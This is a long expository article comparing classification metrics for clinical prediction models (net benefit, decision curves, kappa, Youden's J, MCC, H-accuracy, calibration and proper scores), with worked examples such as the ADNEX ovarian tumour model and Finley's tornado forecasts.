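Two real models for prostate cancer, Sunnybrook and PCPT, gave a similar result. In a study that Vickers and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper, the models had AUC-ROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. Neither had a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised result on the usual blood test, unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%. Few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

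The harm can also be limited to some users. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) presents a model that detects a heart valve defect on ultrasound. The model was better than both defaults at thresholds above about 23%, but slightly worse than treating everyone as positive at lower thresholds.

A model with good probabilities can still lead to bad decisions if its user applies the wrong threshold. Suppose a hospital keeps the 10% threshold for ADNEX although its surgeons consider a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The 20 misses and 164 false alarms are then as bad as 20 × 19 + 164 = 544 false alarms. Operating on everyone would cause 460, so using the labels is worse, even though their balanced accuracy is 0.80.

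### Accuracy as net benefit at equal costs

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the exchange rate is 1. Net benefit is then (TP − FP) / n, and adding the share of negative cases gives accuracy:

accuracy = net benefit at 50% + (1 − π).

If false positives and false negatives count equally, net benefit is negative whenever the accuracy paradox arises, as it did with Finley's forecasts. Flores and colleagues call accuracy an unrealistic special case of net benefit. In their prostate cancer screening example, using accuracy would mean weighting death the same as the erectile dysfunction that unnecessary treatment can cause.

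Balanced accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same relative weight as net benefit does when the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 48.5% in the ADNEX test. At that threshold, net benefit divided by the prevalence is Youden's J.

### The theorem about H-accuracy

Cabitza and Campagner proved that one version of H-accuracy is a rescaled net benefit. It requires three settings:

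- The priority of the positive class is (1 − t) × π / α and that of the negative class is t × (1 − π) / α, where α is the sum of the two numerators.
- All cases have the same difficulty.
- The gradual credit for confidence gives way to a step. A positive case earns 1 if its estimated probability is at least t, a negative case earns 1 if its estimated probability is below t, and all other cases earn 0.

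H-accuracy is then a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and

net benefit = (α × H-accuracy − t × (1 − π)) / (1 − t).

For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, α is 0.488 and the priorities are 0.895 and 0.105. H-accuracy is 0.895 × 0.954 + 0.105 × 0.643 = 0.921, and the formula gives (0.488 × 0.921 − 0.051) / 0.9 = 0.443, as before. When the prevalence and the threshold are both 50%, net benefit is balanced accuracy minus one half.

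The values α, t and π are constant when the test set and threshold are fixed, so this version of H-accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as net benefit. This follows from rearranging the definitions, and the same proof works for any score that is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity.

The theorem does not show that H-accuracy measures the value of decisions in general, because it applies to a version with the difficulty weights turned off and the confidence penalty replaced. Those two terms caused the lower scores in the knee study, and none of the nine variants in that study used the theorem's settings. With the penalty on, two models that lead to the same decisions can get different scores because one is more confident.

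However, net benefit compares a model with default policies that ignore differences between patients, so a model that finds only the easy cases, which a doctor would recognize anyway, can have a high net benefit but change few decisions. Analysts can avoid this by also comparing the model with the doctors' own decisions.

### Disagreement about the threshold

Preferred thresholds vary among patients and among clinicians. A man with young children may accept a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want to wait. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms per true positive, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to 1.5.

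Decision curves deal with this by showing net benefit across the whole range of thresholds. ADNEX was better than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. If the best policy changes within the range, Vickers and colleagues conclude that the model's benefit is unproven or limited to people with certain preferences.

Averaging the curve into a single number is valid only under specific assumptions, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. Net benefit sets the value of a true positive to 1 at every threshold. But one surgeon may have a lower threshold than another because she considers a missed cancer worse, or because she considers the operation less harmful. In the first case her true positives should count for more in the average, and the curve doesn't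 show which case applies. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) therefore weights each threshold by how common it is in the population and by how much is at stake for the people who hold it. The Brier score also averages over thresholds, using its own weights.

A more basic objection is that nobody can put a number on these harms. Vickers and colleagues reply that anyone who acts on a model's output needs a threshold anyway. If nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model can't guide a decision, so there is no point in evaluating its usefulness.

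Sometimes you can calculate the threshold from a trial's results. In their example, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a person has a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

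This reply shows that users need a threshold, but not that their threshold reflects the harms. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses a threshold of 7.5% for prescribing statins, which implies that the drugs help someone who would develop heart disease about 12 times as much as they harm someone who wouldn't. A doctor who follows a guideline may never have considered that ratio. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't based on the harms and benefits of a specific action.

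Some recent studies have chosen thresholds badly. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) defined the reasonable thresholds as those at which its model beat both defaults, which guaranteed that the model would pass the test. It then chose a working threshold by maximizing Youden's J. *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy* (2026) reviewed 29 studies of patients with Crohn's disease, 16 of which used decision curves. One of those 16 plotted thresholds from 5% to 95%, although only 10% to 50% made sense for deciding whether to change drugs. By contrast, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) fixed a range of 5% to 30% in advance, stated the cost ratios of 19 and 2.3 that it implied, and marked thresholds outside it as background.

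Using a model can also do harm or cost money, for instance if it requires an invasive test. Vickers and Elkin's method subtracts this harm from net benefit. To estimate the harm, users decide how many patients they would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, and divide 1 by that number. ADNEX's gain of 0.0144 is equivalent to finding one more cancer per 69 women. If a surgeon would test at most 50 women to find one cancer, the harm would be 0.02, which is more than the gain.

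### Limited capacity

The threshold rule applies to each patient separately. A hospital with room for only 400 advanced operations can't offer one to all 578 women whom ADNEX flagged, whatever the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. It would have to choose the 400 with the highest estimated risk.

When a hospital has a fixed number of places, K, to fill, the number of false alarms is K minus the number of true positives. Each additional true positive therefore removes a false alarm, so the classifier with the most true positives among its top K cases has the highest net benefit at any cost ratio. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit, precision and sensitivity all rank classifiers in the same order in this setting, so the simpler measures are enough, although net benefit is still valid. The hospital also can't treat everyone, so it should compare the model with its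 current way of choosing patients.

Limits like these are common outside medicine. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* (2026) proposes using net benefit to judge whether intelligence tests improve decisions about school places or extra support, and lists the number of places among the factors that determine the answer.

### Prevalence, and whether to standardize

Net benefit can be no higher than the prevalence, so a value of 0.06 can be excellent where 10% of patients are ill and poor where half are. Standardized net benefit divides net benefit by the prevalence, so its maximum is always 1. According to Van Calster and colleagues, data scientists and clinicians may find it convenient for comparing populations, but decision scientists object that prevalence is part of what makes a model useful and that the standardized number lacks net benefit's plain meaning.

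ADNEX gives the decision scientists an argument. The next table returns to the clinic where 10% of tumours are malignant, with the model's sensitivity and specificity unchanged:

| | Test (48.5% malignant) | Clinic (10% malignant) |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of ADNEX | 0.443 | 0.060 |
| Net benefit of operating on everyone | 0.428 | 0 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| Unnecessary operations avoided per 100 women, at equal benefit | 13 | 54 |
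| Standardized net benefit | 0.912 | 0.597 |
| Relative utility | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The model would be about four times as useful in the clinic as in the test, because operating on everyone is a much worse policy in the clinic. Relative utility and the plain gain both rise, but standardized net benefit falls by a third. It compares the model with operating on no one, even though operating on everyone is the better default in the test.

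Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023), in *Applicability Area*, object that decision curves hold prevalence constant, although it varies between hospitals and even within one. They calculate the range of prevalence in which a classifier is better than both defaults. By their formulas, ADNEX's labels at a cost ratio of 9 are worth using where between 4% and 61% of tumours are malignant. This range is helpful to a buyer if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Their summary score is less helpful because it adds up such ranges over all possible cut-offs, including ones nobody would use, and counts a tiny gain the same as a large one.

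The problem is most serious when researchers set the prevalence by recruiting fixed numbers of ill and healthy people. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025), 33.8% of the participants had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% of patients in a real emergency department. The paper warns that its net benefit is inflated and its thresholds don't carry over to practice.

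### Gains within sampling error

Gains in net benefit are often small, and so are many test sets, so a gain may be due to chance. Using ADNEX differs from operating on everyone only for the 316 women whom the model labelled negative. Calculated from those women, the gain from using ADNEX is 13 operations per 100 women, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 23, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, includes the 0.428 for operating on everyone, but this comparison is misleading because a sample that happens to contain more cancers raises both figures.

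Many useful models would not pass such a test. In their 2023 paper, Vickers and colleagues construct a prostate cancer model that is well calibrated, has an AUC-ROC of 0.76 and would avoid nine biopsies per 100 men at a 10% threshold. With 600 men, its gain over biopsying everyone has a p-value of 0.058. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result at that threshold. It would need 12,000 men at a 7.5% threshold, and 250,000 would be too few at 5%.

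They argue that significance is the wrong criterion. A doctor who sees a patient tomorrow has to choose some policy, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is. Uncertainty matters instead when deciding whether to collect more data. They suggest estimating the probability that the model is the best policy, or the value of collecting more data. Other statisticians, including Kerr, Marsh and Janes, reply that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues report confidence intervals for net benefit but note that doing so contradicts the principles of decision analysis.

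The argument against significance tests is convincing when the options cost the same and the estimates are unbiased. It is weaker when a hospital must pay to replace a policy that works, or when developers report only the best-looking of several models. Vickers and colleagues themselves want good statistical evidence that a model predicts anything before they look at its decision curve.

Small studies can make a fragile gain look impressive. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief* (2026) tested a model for patients with pesticide poisoning on 42 people. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit was 0.254, compared with 0.233 for treating everyone, which the paper reports as 19 fewer unnecessary interventions per 100 patients, or eight among the 42 tested. One missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary interventions at this threshold, so one more miss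 would have turned the gain into a loss.

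## Chance agreement: how much of a score a guesser would get

Net benefit compares a classifier with policies that ignore the individual patient, and it needs a cost ratio to do so. Several older scores make a similar comparison without costs. They estimate what a guesser would have scored on the same cases and show how far the classifier exceeds it. This bears on Cabitza and Campagner's objection that accuracy rewards luck, but "right by chance" can mean three different things:

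- A classifier that ignores the case in front of it still gets some cases right, so a score means little until we know what such a classifier would get.
- Two sets of labels match on some cases merely because both use one label often. If 90% of patients are healthy and a doctor calls a random 90% of them healthy, she is right about 82% of the time.
- A classifier can give the right label with an estimated probability barely above one half.

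The first two can be worked out from the four counts alone. The third requires the estimated probabilities, and is a matter of confidence.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same cases. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show why the share of matching answers is not enough. Two raters who work independently and each answer "positive" half the time will agree on 50% of cases. Their agreement rises to 58% if each answers "positive" 70% of the time, and to 82% if each does so 90% of the time.

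This expected figure is the chance agreement. When one of the raters is the classifier and the other is the true class, the observed agreement is simply accuracy. Writing q for the share of cases that the classifier labels positive,

chance agreement = π × q + (1 − π) × (1 − q)

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

ADNEX labelled 578 of the 894 women positive, so q is 0.647. Chance agreement is 0.485 × 0.647 + 0.515 × 0.353 = 0.496, and kappa is (0.794 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496) = 0.59. Someone who flagged 578 women at random would mislabel about 451 of the 894, while ADNEX mislabelled 184, which is 59% fewer.

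Kappa compares a classifier with a guesser that uses each label as often as the classifier does, which is not always the best way to guess. Finley forecast a tornado on 3.6% of occasions. Random guessing at that rate would have been right 94.7% of the time, so Finley's 96.6% gives him a kappa of 0.36, even though never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate. A positive kappa therefore doesn't rule out the accuracy paradox. Ferrer's comparison with the best constant answer reveals it. When both kinds of error count equally, Finley's 95 errors are divided by the 51 that never forecasting a tornado would have produced. The result is 1.86, and any value above 1 means that the constant forecast would have been better.

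### Why every guesser has a J of 0

A guesser's accuracy depends on how often it uses each label. If 1% of cases are positive, a guesser that calls half of them positive has an expected accuracy of 0.50, one that calls 1% positive has 0.98, and one that calls none positive has 0.99.

Youden's J avoids this. A guesser flags the same share of the positives as of the negatives, so its expected J is 0 at any prevalence. With two classes, J is balanced accuracy rescaled so that a guesser's expected score is 0 and a perfect score is 1, which corrects it for chance. ADNEX's balanced accuracy of 0.80 is 60% of the way from a guesser's 0.50 to a perfect 1, so its J is 0.60.

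The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between true and predicted classes, also comes from the four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 if every label is right, −1 if every label is wrong, and 0 if labels and classes are unrelated. For ADNEX it is 0.62.

These three scores are closer relatives than their usual formulas suggest. Let E be the share of true positives in excess of what a guesser with the same q would find. ADNEX found 414 cancers and the guesser would find about 281, so E is 133 / 894 = 0.149. Formulas in Foulle (2025), in *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models*, reduce to

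- J = E / [π(1 − π)]
- kappa = 2E / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]
- MCC = E / √[π(1 − π) q(1 − q)]

With two classes, then, the three always have the same sign, and all are 0 for a classifier that ignores the case. They are equal when q = π, meaning that the classifier uses the positive label as often as it should. Otherwise they can disagree about which classifier is better, as they do for the two AI judges from Collot and colleagues' golden set:

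| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 |

A has the higher J, B has the higher kappa, and the two have nearly the same MCC. Subtracting chance doesn't show which to choose, because misses and false alarms are still weighted differently in each score.

### What happens to kappa when positives are rare

Take the classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and make the positive class rarer:

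| Prevalence | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The classifier is equally good at telling the classes apart in every row, but kappa falls almost to 0. Among 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, it makes 10 misses and 990 false alarms, or 1,000 errors. A guesser who flagged the same number of cases at random would make about 1,158. Kappa is the share of the guesser's errors that the classifier avoids, which is only 14% here. But the classifier finds 90 of the 100 positive cases, while the guesser would find about 11.

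### Is the fall a flaw?

Collot and colleagues object that kappa can fall close to zero even when a judge does well on the rare class, and that "correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known". Kappa was designed for two raters who might both be guessing, and its value is the same if you swap the classifier and the truth. But when the truth comes from a tissue examination after surgery, only the classifier might be guessing.

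The objection is fair to Cohen's formula but too broad as a rule about chance correction, since J, the score they recommend, is itself corrected for chance. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, writes it in the same form as kappa:

J = (sensitivity − q) / (1 − π).

A guesser who flags a share q of all cases has a sensitivity of q, so the numerator is the classifier's sensitivity minus the guesser's. For ADNEX this gives (0.954 − 0.647) / 0.515 = 0.60. Powers prefers J because it is the probability that a prediction is informed rather than guessed, while Cohen's kappa has no known interpretation as a probability.

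Vach and Gerke argue that any reasonable measure of agreement has to take prevalence into account, and that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80% of cases. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, and kappa is −0.11.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the paper rearranged the agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. The low kappa reflects how little the examiners agreed about the rare answer, although the paper treats it as a distortion caused by prevalence. In the real data, at least one examiner said "no" for eight eyes, and both said "no" for only one of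 them. In the rearranged data, both said "no" for 26 of 33 such eyes. Eight eyes are still too few to say much about how well the examiners agree on "no".

A related complaint is that kappa is lower when two raters use each label about as often as each other. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, at a fixed level of agreement, raters with similar label frequencies get a lower kappa than raters with different ones. Whether this is unfair depends on the errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 cases are positive. Classifier X labels the right number of cases positive, 90, but mislabels all 10 negatives. Classifier Y labels 70 cases positive, all correctly, and recognizes all 10 negatives. Both have an accuracy of 0.80. Kappa is −0.11 for X and 0.41 for Y, and few people would want X to score higher.

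Gwet's AC1, a popular substitute for kappa, reverses the order, giving X 0.76 and Y 0.71. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the serious criticism of kappa that motivates AC1. Two experts may both say "positive" most of the time because they correctly recognize that most cases are positive, yet kappa treats them as if they always guessed. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some cases. But Vach and Gerke show that AC1 can be close to 1 for raters whose answers are unrelated. For example, two people who each say "yes" to a random 1% of cases have an AC1 of 0.98.

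Researchers who test AI judges now run into the same problem with rare violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, compares AI judges with human annotators. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox, but low prevalence only pulls kappa toward 0 and can't make it negative. Kappa is negative only when J is also negative, meaning the judge flagged a smaller share of the violations than of the harmless cases. A judge that flags five of 500 cases and misses all five real violations agrees with the annotators 98% of the time and has a kappa of −0.01. With so few violations, the misses may be bad luck, but then no score from the test can show that the judge detects violations.

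*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does not report kappa because its test sets are deliberately skewed. That avoids a misleadingly low number, but raw agreement on a skewed set is misleadingly high. The share of right answers in each class would have been more informative than either measure.

Other researchers use the gap between the two figures as a finding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of AI judges, defines "kappa deflation" as raw agreement minus kappa and uses it to measure how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. This is close to the claim that accuracy overstates usefulness, but the gap is a poor measure of it. Algebraically, it equals

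chance agreement × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − chance agreement),

so it depends on the class mix as well as the judge. For the classifier in the table it is 0.10 at 50% prevalence and 0.76 at 1%, with no change in its ability to discriminate. Even the 0.10 is only a change of scale, from one where a guesser gets 0.50 to one where a guesser gets 0.

So the low kappa correctly measures the share of a guesser's errors that the classifier avoids in this population, if a miss counts the same as a false alarm. But it doesn't show how well the classifier separates the classes, and kappas from populations with different prevalence are not comparable.

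### The case for the Matthews coefficient

In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (2019), Delgado and Tibau found unbalanced situations in which a worse classifier gets a higher kappa and MCC behaves differently. Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, the best-known advocates of MCC, recommended it over accuracy and F1 in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), and proposed it as the standard measure for two-class problems in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023).

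In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue against balanced accuracy mainly because it guarantees less than MCC does. A high MCC guarantees that four rates are high: sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of negative labels that are correct. A high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of them. The guarantee for MCC holds because MCC² equals J multiplied by markedness, which is precision plus the share of correct negative labels, minus 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least MCC², and so is each of the four rates. An MCC of 0.9 therefore means that all four rates are at least 0.81.

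One example is a test that finds 100 of 101 ill people but also flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its Youden's J is 0.94, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.14. The low MCC is a useful warning, because only 2% of the positive results are right.

However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the MCC falls. An MCC of 0.5 ensures only that each rate is at least 0.25, and a reader can't tell from a low MCC which rate is low. In the example, the precision is more informative than the MCC.

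Chicco and colleagues also concede that J has two important advantages over MCC. Students who copy a quarter of the answers in a yes/no exam and guess the rest have an average J of 0.25, as Peirce's reasoning implies, but their MCC can be well above or below that. An MCC near 0 is therefore no evidence that a classifier is guessing. MCC is also unsafe for comparing results from data sets with different class mixes, as Guesné and colleagues' molecule example showed.

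Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, adds that MCC favours classifiers that predict one label more often than the other, whatever the true class sizes are. Suppose that half of the cases are positive, and that one classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 while another has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.60. Both have an accuracy of 0.80, a J of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.60. But MCC is 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, only because the second calls 70% of cases positive. The second would be preferable only if missing a positive were worse than raising a false alarm, yet MCC would also be 0.65 for a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1. Ferrer prefers expected cost to MCC because its users have to state how bad each kind of error is.

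### Formal results on guessers

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea of a fair baseline. A measure has a *constant baseline* if random labels get the same expected score however often each label occurs, excluding labellings that use only one label. Balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC have this property, while accuracy and F1 don't.

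They also proved that no two-class measure with a constant baseline can both behave like a distance and always improve when an error is corrected. Accuracy behaves like a distance, which is useful when the reference labels contain mistakes. If 95% of the reference labels are right and a classifier agrees with 90% of them, its true accuracy is at least 85%, because at worst the 5% of wrong labels and the 10% of disagreements add up. You can't add errors this way with chance-corrected scores.

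With three or more classes, additional errors can raise both MCC and kappa. In an example in the appendix of *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, they raise MCC from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02. With two classes, additional errors can raise kappa only if the classifier is already worse than a guesser, and they can never raise MCC.

A more serious problem is that a good overall score no longer shows that every label is informative. Foulle calls a classifier better than random only if each label goes to a larger share of its own class than of any other class. With K classes, every such classifier has a balanced accuracy above 1/K, but a classifier can also score above 1/K without meeting this condition. Suppose a scan classifier always recognizes healthy patients, labels 90% of benign tumours "benign" and 10% "malignant", and labels 95% of malignant tumours "benign"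 and 5% "malignant". Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.90 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.65, almost twice a guesser's 0.33, yet a benign tumour is twice as likely as a malignant one to be called malignant. Foulle calculates that classifiers that fail his test make up 90% of the space of possible three-class classifiers, compared with 50% for two classes.

### What skill above chance is worth

With two classes, J, kappa and MCC are positive exactly when TP × TN is greater than FP × FN. Dividing both sides by TP × FN gives

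TN / FN > FP / TP.

These two ratios are Hoessly's two conditions in another form: the labels are worth using at cost ratios between FP / TP and TN / FN. A positive score therefore guarantees that there is some cost ratio at which the classifier is worth using. It doesn't show which ratios those are, or whether any real user has one of them:

| | Kappa | Youden's J | Cost ratios at which the labels are worth using |
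|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.4 to 14.8 |
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.6 to 117 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, at 1% prevalence | 0.14 | 0.80 | 11 to 891 |

Someone who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would benefit from using the classifier with a kappa of 0.14. In the ADNEX test, however, the same person would do better to treat every woman as having cancer than to follow labels with a kappa of 0.59.

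## Confidence and calibration: what a right or wrong label leaves out

Accuracy and balanced accuracy count a correct label the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99, and correcting the score for chance doesn't change this. A surgeon reading the label "torn" would want to know the probability, because a label at 0.51 is close to a guess. A change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 wouldn't matter to the surgeon, but it switches the label and changes the number of correct answers by one.

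*Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (Harrell, 2017) simulated 400 people whose age and sex both strongly affected an outcome. A model that used only age had a higher accuracy than one that used both, even though AUC-ROC and a standard statistical test showed that sex was an important predictor. Some of this was luck, since at a 50% threshold no model can be more accurate on average than one with the true probabilities. But luck affects accuracy especially strongly because accuracy ignores every change in a probability that doesn't cross the threshold.

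### A penalty that rewards overconfidence

H-accuracy is meant to account for the predicted probabilities that accuracy ignores. Cabitza and Campagner think a model should abstain when its confidence is below a threshold τ, as an unsure expert would, so they give only partial credit for a right answer below τ. A wrong answer gets no credit at any level of confidence.

Because a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its probability, exaggerating a model's probabilities can't lower its confident accuracy. In the earlier example of six knee scans, confident accuracy at τ = 0.75 was 0.70. If we replace the higher of the two probabilities for each scan with 1 and leave the labels alone, the two right answers that had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 now earn full credit. The wrong answer, a healthy knee labelled "torn", still earns 0 when its probability rises from 0.70 to 1. Confident accuracy rises to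 0.875, which is the balanced accuracy. The same change would raise the real knee network's score at τ = 1 from 0.69 to 0.84.

The classifier is now worse, although none of its labels have changed. The radiologist can no longer see which answers are uncertain, and the classifier assigns complete confidence to its wrong answer.

This is not a quirk of six scans. Suppose that among many similar scans, 60% show a tear. The classifier labels them all "torn", and we can work out its average score for different reported probabilities:

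| Reported probability of a tear | H-accuracy credit at τ = 1 (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the truth) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | infinite |

The false report of certainty gets five times as much credit as the truth. The truth scores better in the other two columns. Squared error is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The Brier score is the average squared error over all cases. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so one wrong answer with complete certainty makes it infinite.

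The reason for the penalty is sound, but the penalty doesn't achieve its purpose. If two products give the same labels, the one that exaggerates its confidence more scores better.

### Proper scores and calibration

A score is proper if no forecast can do better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the model reports s, the average squared error is

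q × (1 − s)² + (1 − q) × s² = q × (1 − q) + (s − q)².

The first term on the right is the unavoidable uncertainty of the case. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when s equals q. Log loss is also strictly proper.

Calibration means that estimated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: among women to whom a model gives a 20% risk of cancer, 20% should have it. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels:

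- *Mean* calibration requires only that the average estimate match the prevalence.
- *Weak* calibration also requires that the estimates be neither too extreme nor too timid overall.
- *Moderate* calibration requires agreement at each estimated probability, as in the 20% example.
- *Strong* calibration requires it for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider unachievable in practice.

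ADNEX failed at the first level. Its estimates for the 894 women added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434. The spread of the estimates was about right, but cancer was more common than estimated across nearly the whole range.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every woman in the test a 48.5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a surgeon distinguish higher-risk women from lower-risk ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than ADNEX's 0.133, because the Brier score also reflects how well a model separates the classes. Flores and colleagues, in their paper on clinical priorities, make the same point about calibration, using the example of a weather forecast that always gives the long-run average.

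In the same example, the constant forecast ties with the true probabilities on expected calibration error, a popular measure that groups cases by estimated probability and averages the gaps between the estimates and the observed frequency in each group. Both have no gap. The measure therefore can't be strictly proper under the definition Van Calster and colleagues give, although they list it as strictly proper.

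### Better probabilities, worse accuracy

The adjusted version of ADNEX, which had a slightly higher net benefit than the original but a lower accuracy, came from logistic recalibration. This correction shifts and stretches all the estimates on the log-odds scale but keeps the women in the same order of risk. Van Calster and colleagues computed every measure before and after:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
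|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cancers / predicted cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 | better |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 | better |
| Log loss, summed over all women (lower is better) | 370 | 337 | better |
| AUC-ROC | 0.911 | 0.911 | none |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 | slightly better |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 | worse |
| Balanced accuracy at 10% | 0.799 | 0.700 | worse |
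| Kappa at 10% | 0.592 | 0.392 | worse |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 | worse |
| Matthews coefficient at 10% | 0.625 | 0.480 | worse |

(The paper prints 377 for the second log loss, but the log-likelihood of −337 beside it shows that this is a misprint.)

Every strictly proper measure improved, but every summary measure of classification got worse except the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which rose from 37 to 43.

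Recalibration moved 118 women above the 10% threshold, and 11% of them had cancer. That risk is just high enough for a surgeon who operates at 10%, so the new "malignant" labels were the right ones for that surgeon. But accuracy fell, because 89% of these women did not have cancer and their new labels counted as errors.

Labeling a woman positive raises accuracy on average only if her risk is above 50%, and balanced accuracy only if her risk is above the prevalence, here 48.5%. A surgeon with a 10% threshold also wants positive labels for women with risks between 10% and 48.5%, and those labels lower both scores on average. The uncorrected ADNEX scored better because it underestimated risk. A predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk between 20% and 25%, so the model flagged fewer women than the surgeon intended.

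Some of the improvement in the table was guaranteed, because the correction was chosen to minimize log loss on these same 894 women. But fitting the correction's two adjustable numbers to pure noise would lower log loss by only about 1 on average, and it actually fell by 33.

A simulation by the same team removes this doubt, because they chose the true probabilities themselves. They generated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 patients each, with a prevalence of 30%, and again used a threshold of 10%. One of the distorted models made the probabilities too extreme. It divided those below 50% by ten and moved higher ones nine tenths of the way to 100%, so a risk of 30% became 3% and a risk of 70% became 97%.

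| Measure | True probabilities | Exaggerated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Balanced accuracy at 10% | 0.567 | 0.624 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| Log loss per patient (lower is better) | 0.530 | 0.776 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.231 | 0.096 |

The exaggerated model has far higher accuracy than the true probabilities, but its net benefit is much lower than the 0.227 that treating everyone would score.

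Accuracy is still a proper score at a threshold of 50%, where no forecast can have a higher expected accuracy than the true probabilities. The same holds for balanced accuracy when the threshold equals the prevalence. The problem arises when a threshold is chosen for one relative weighting of false positives and false negatives, and the labels are then scored by another. A developer who recalibrates a medical model and watches only accuracy at the clinical threshold may well undo the improvement.

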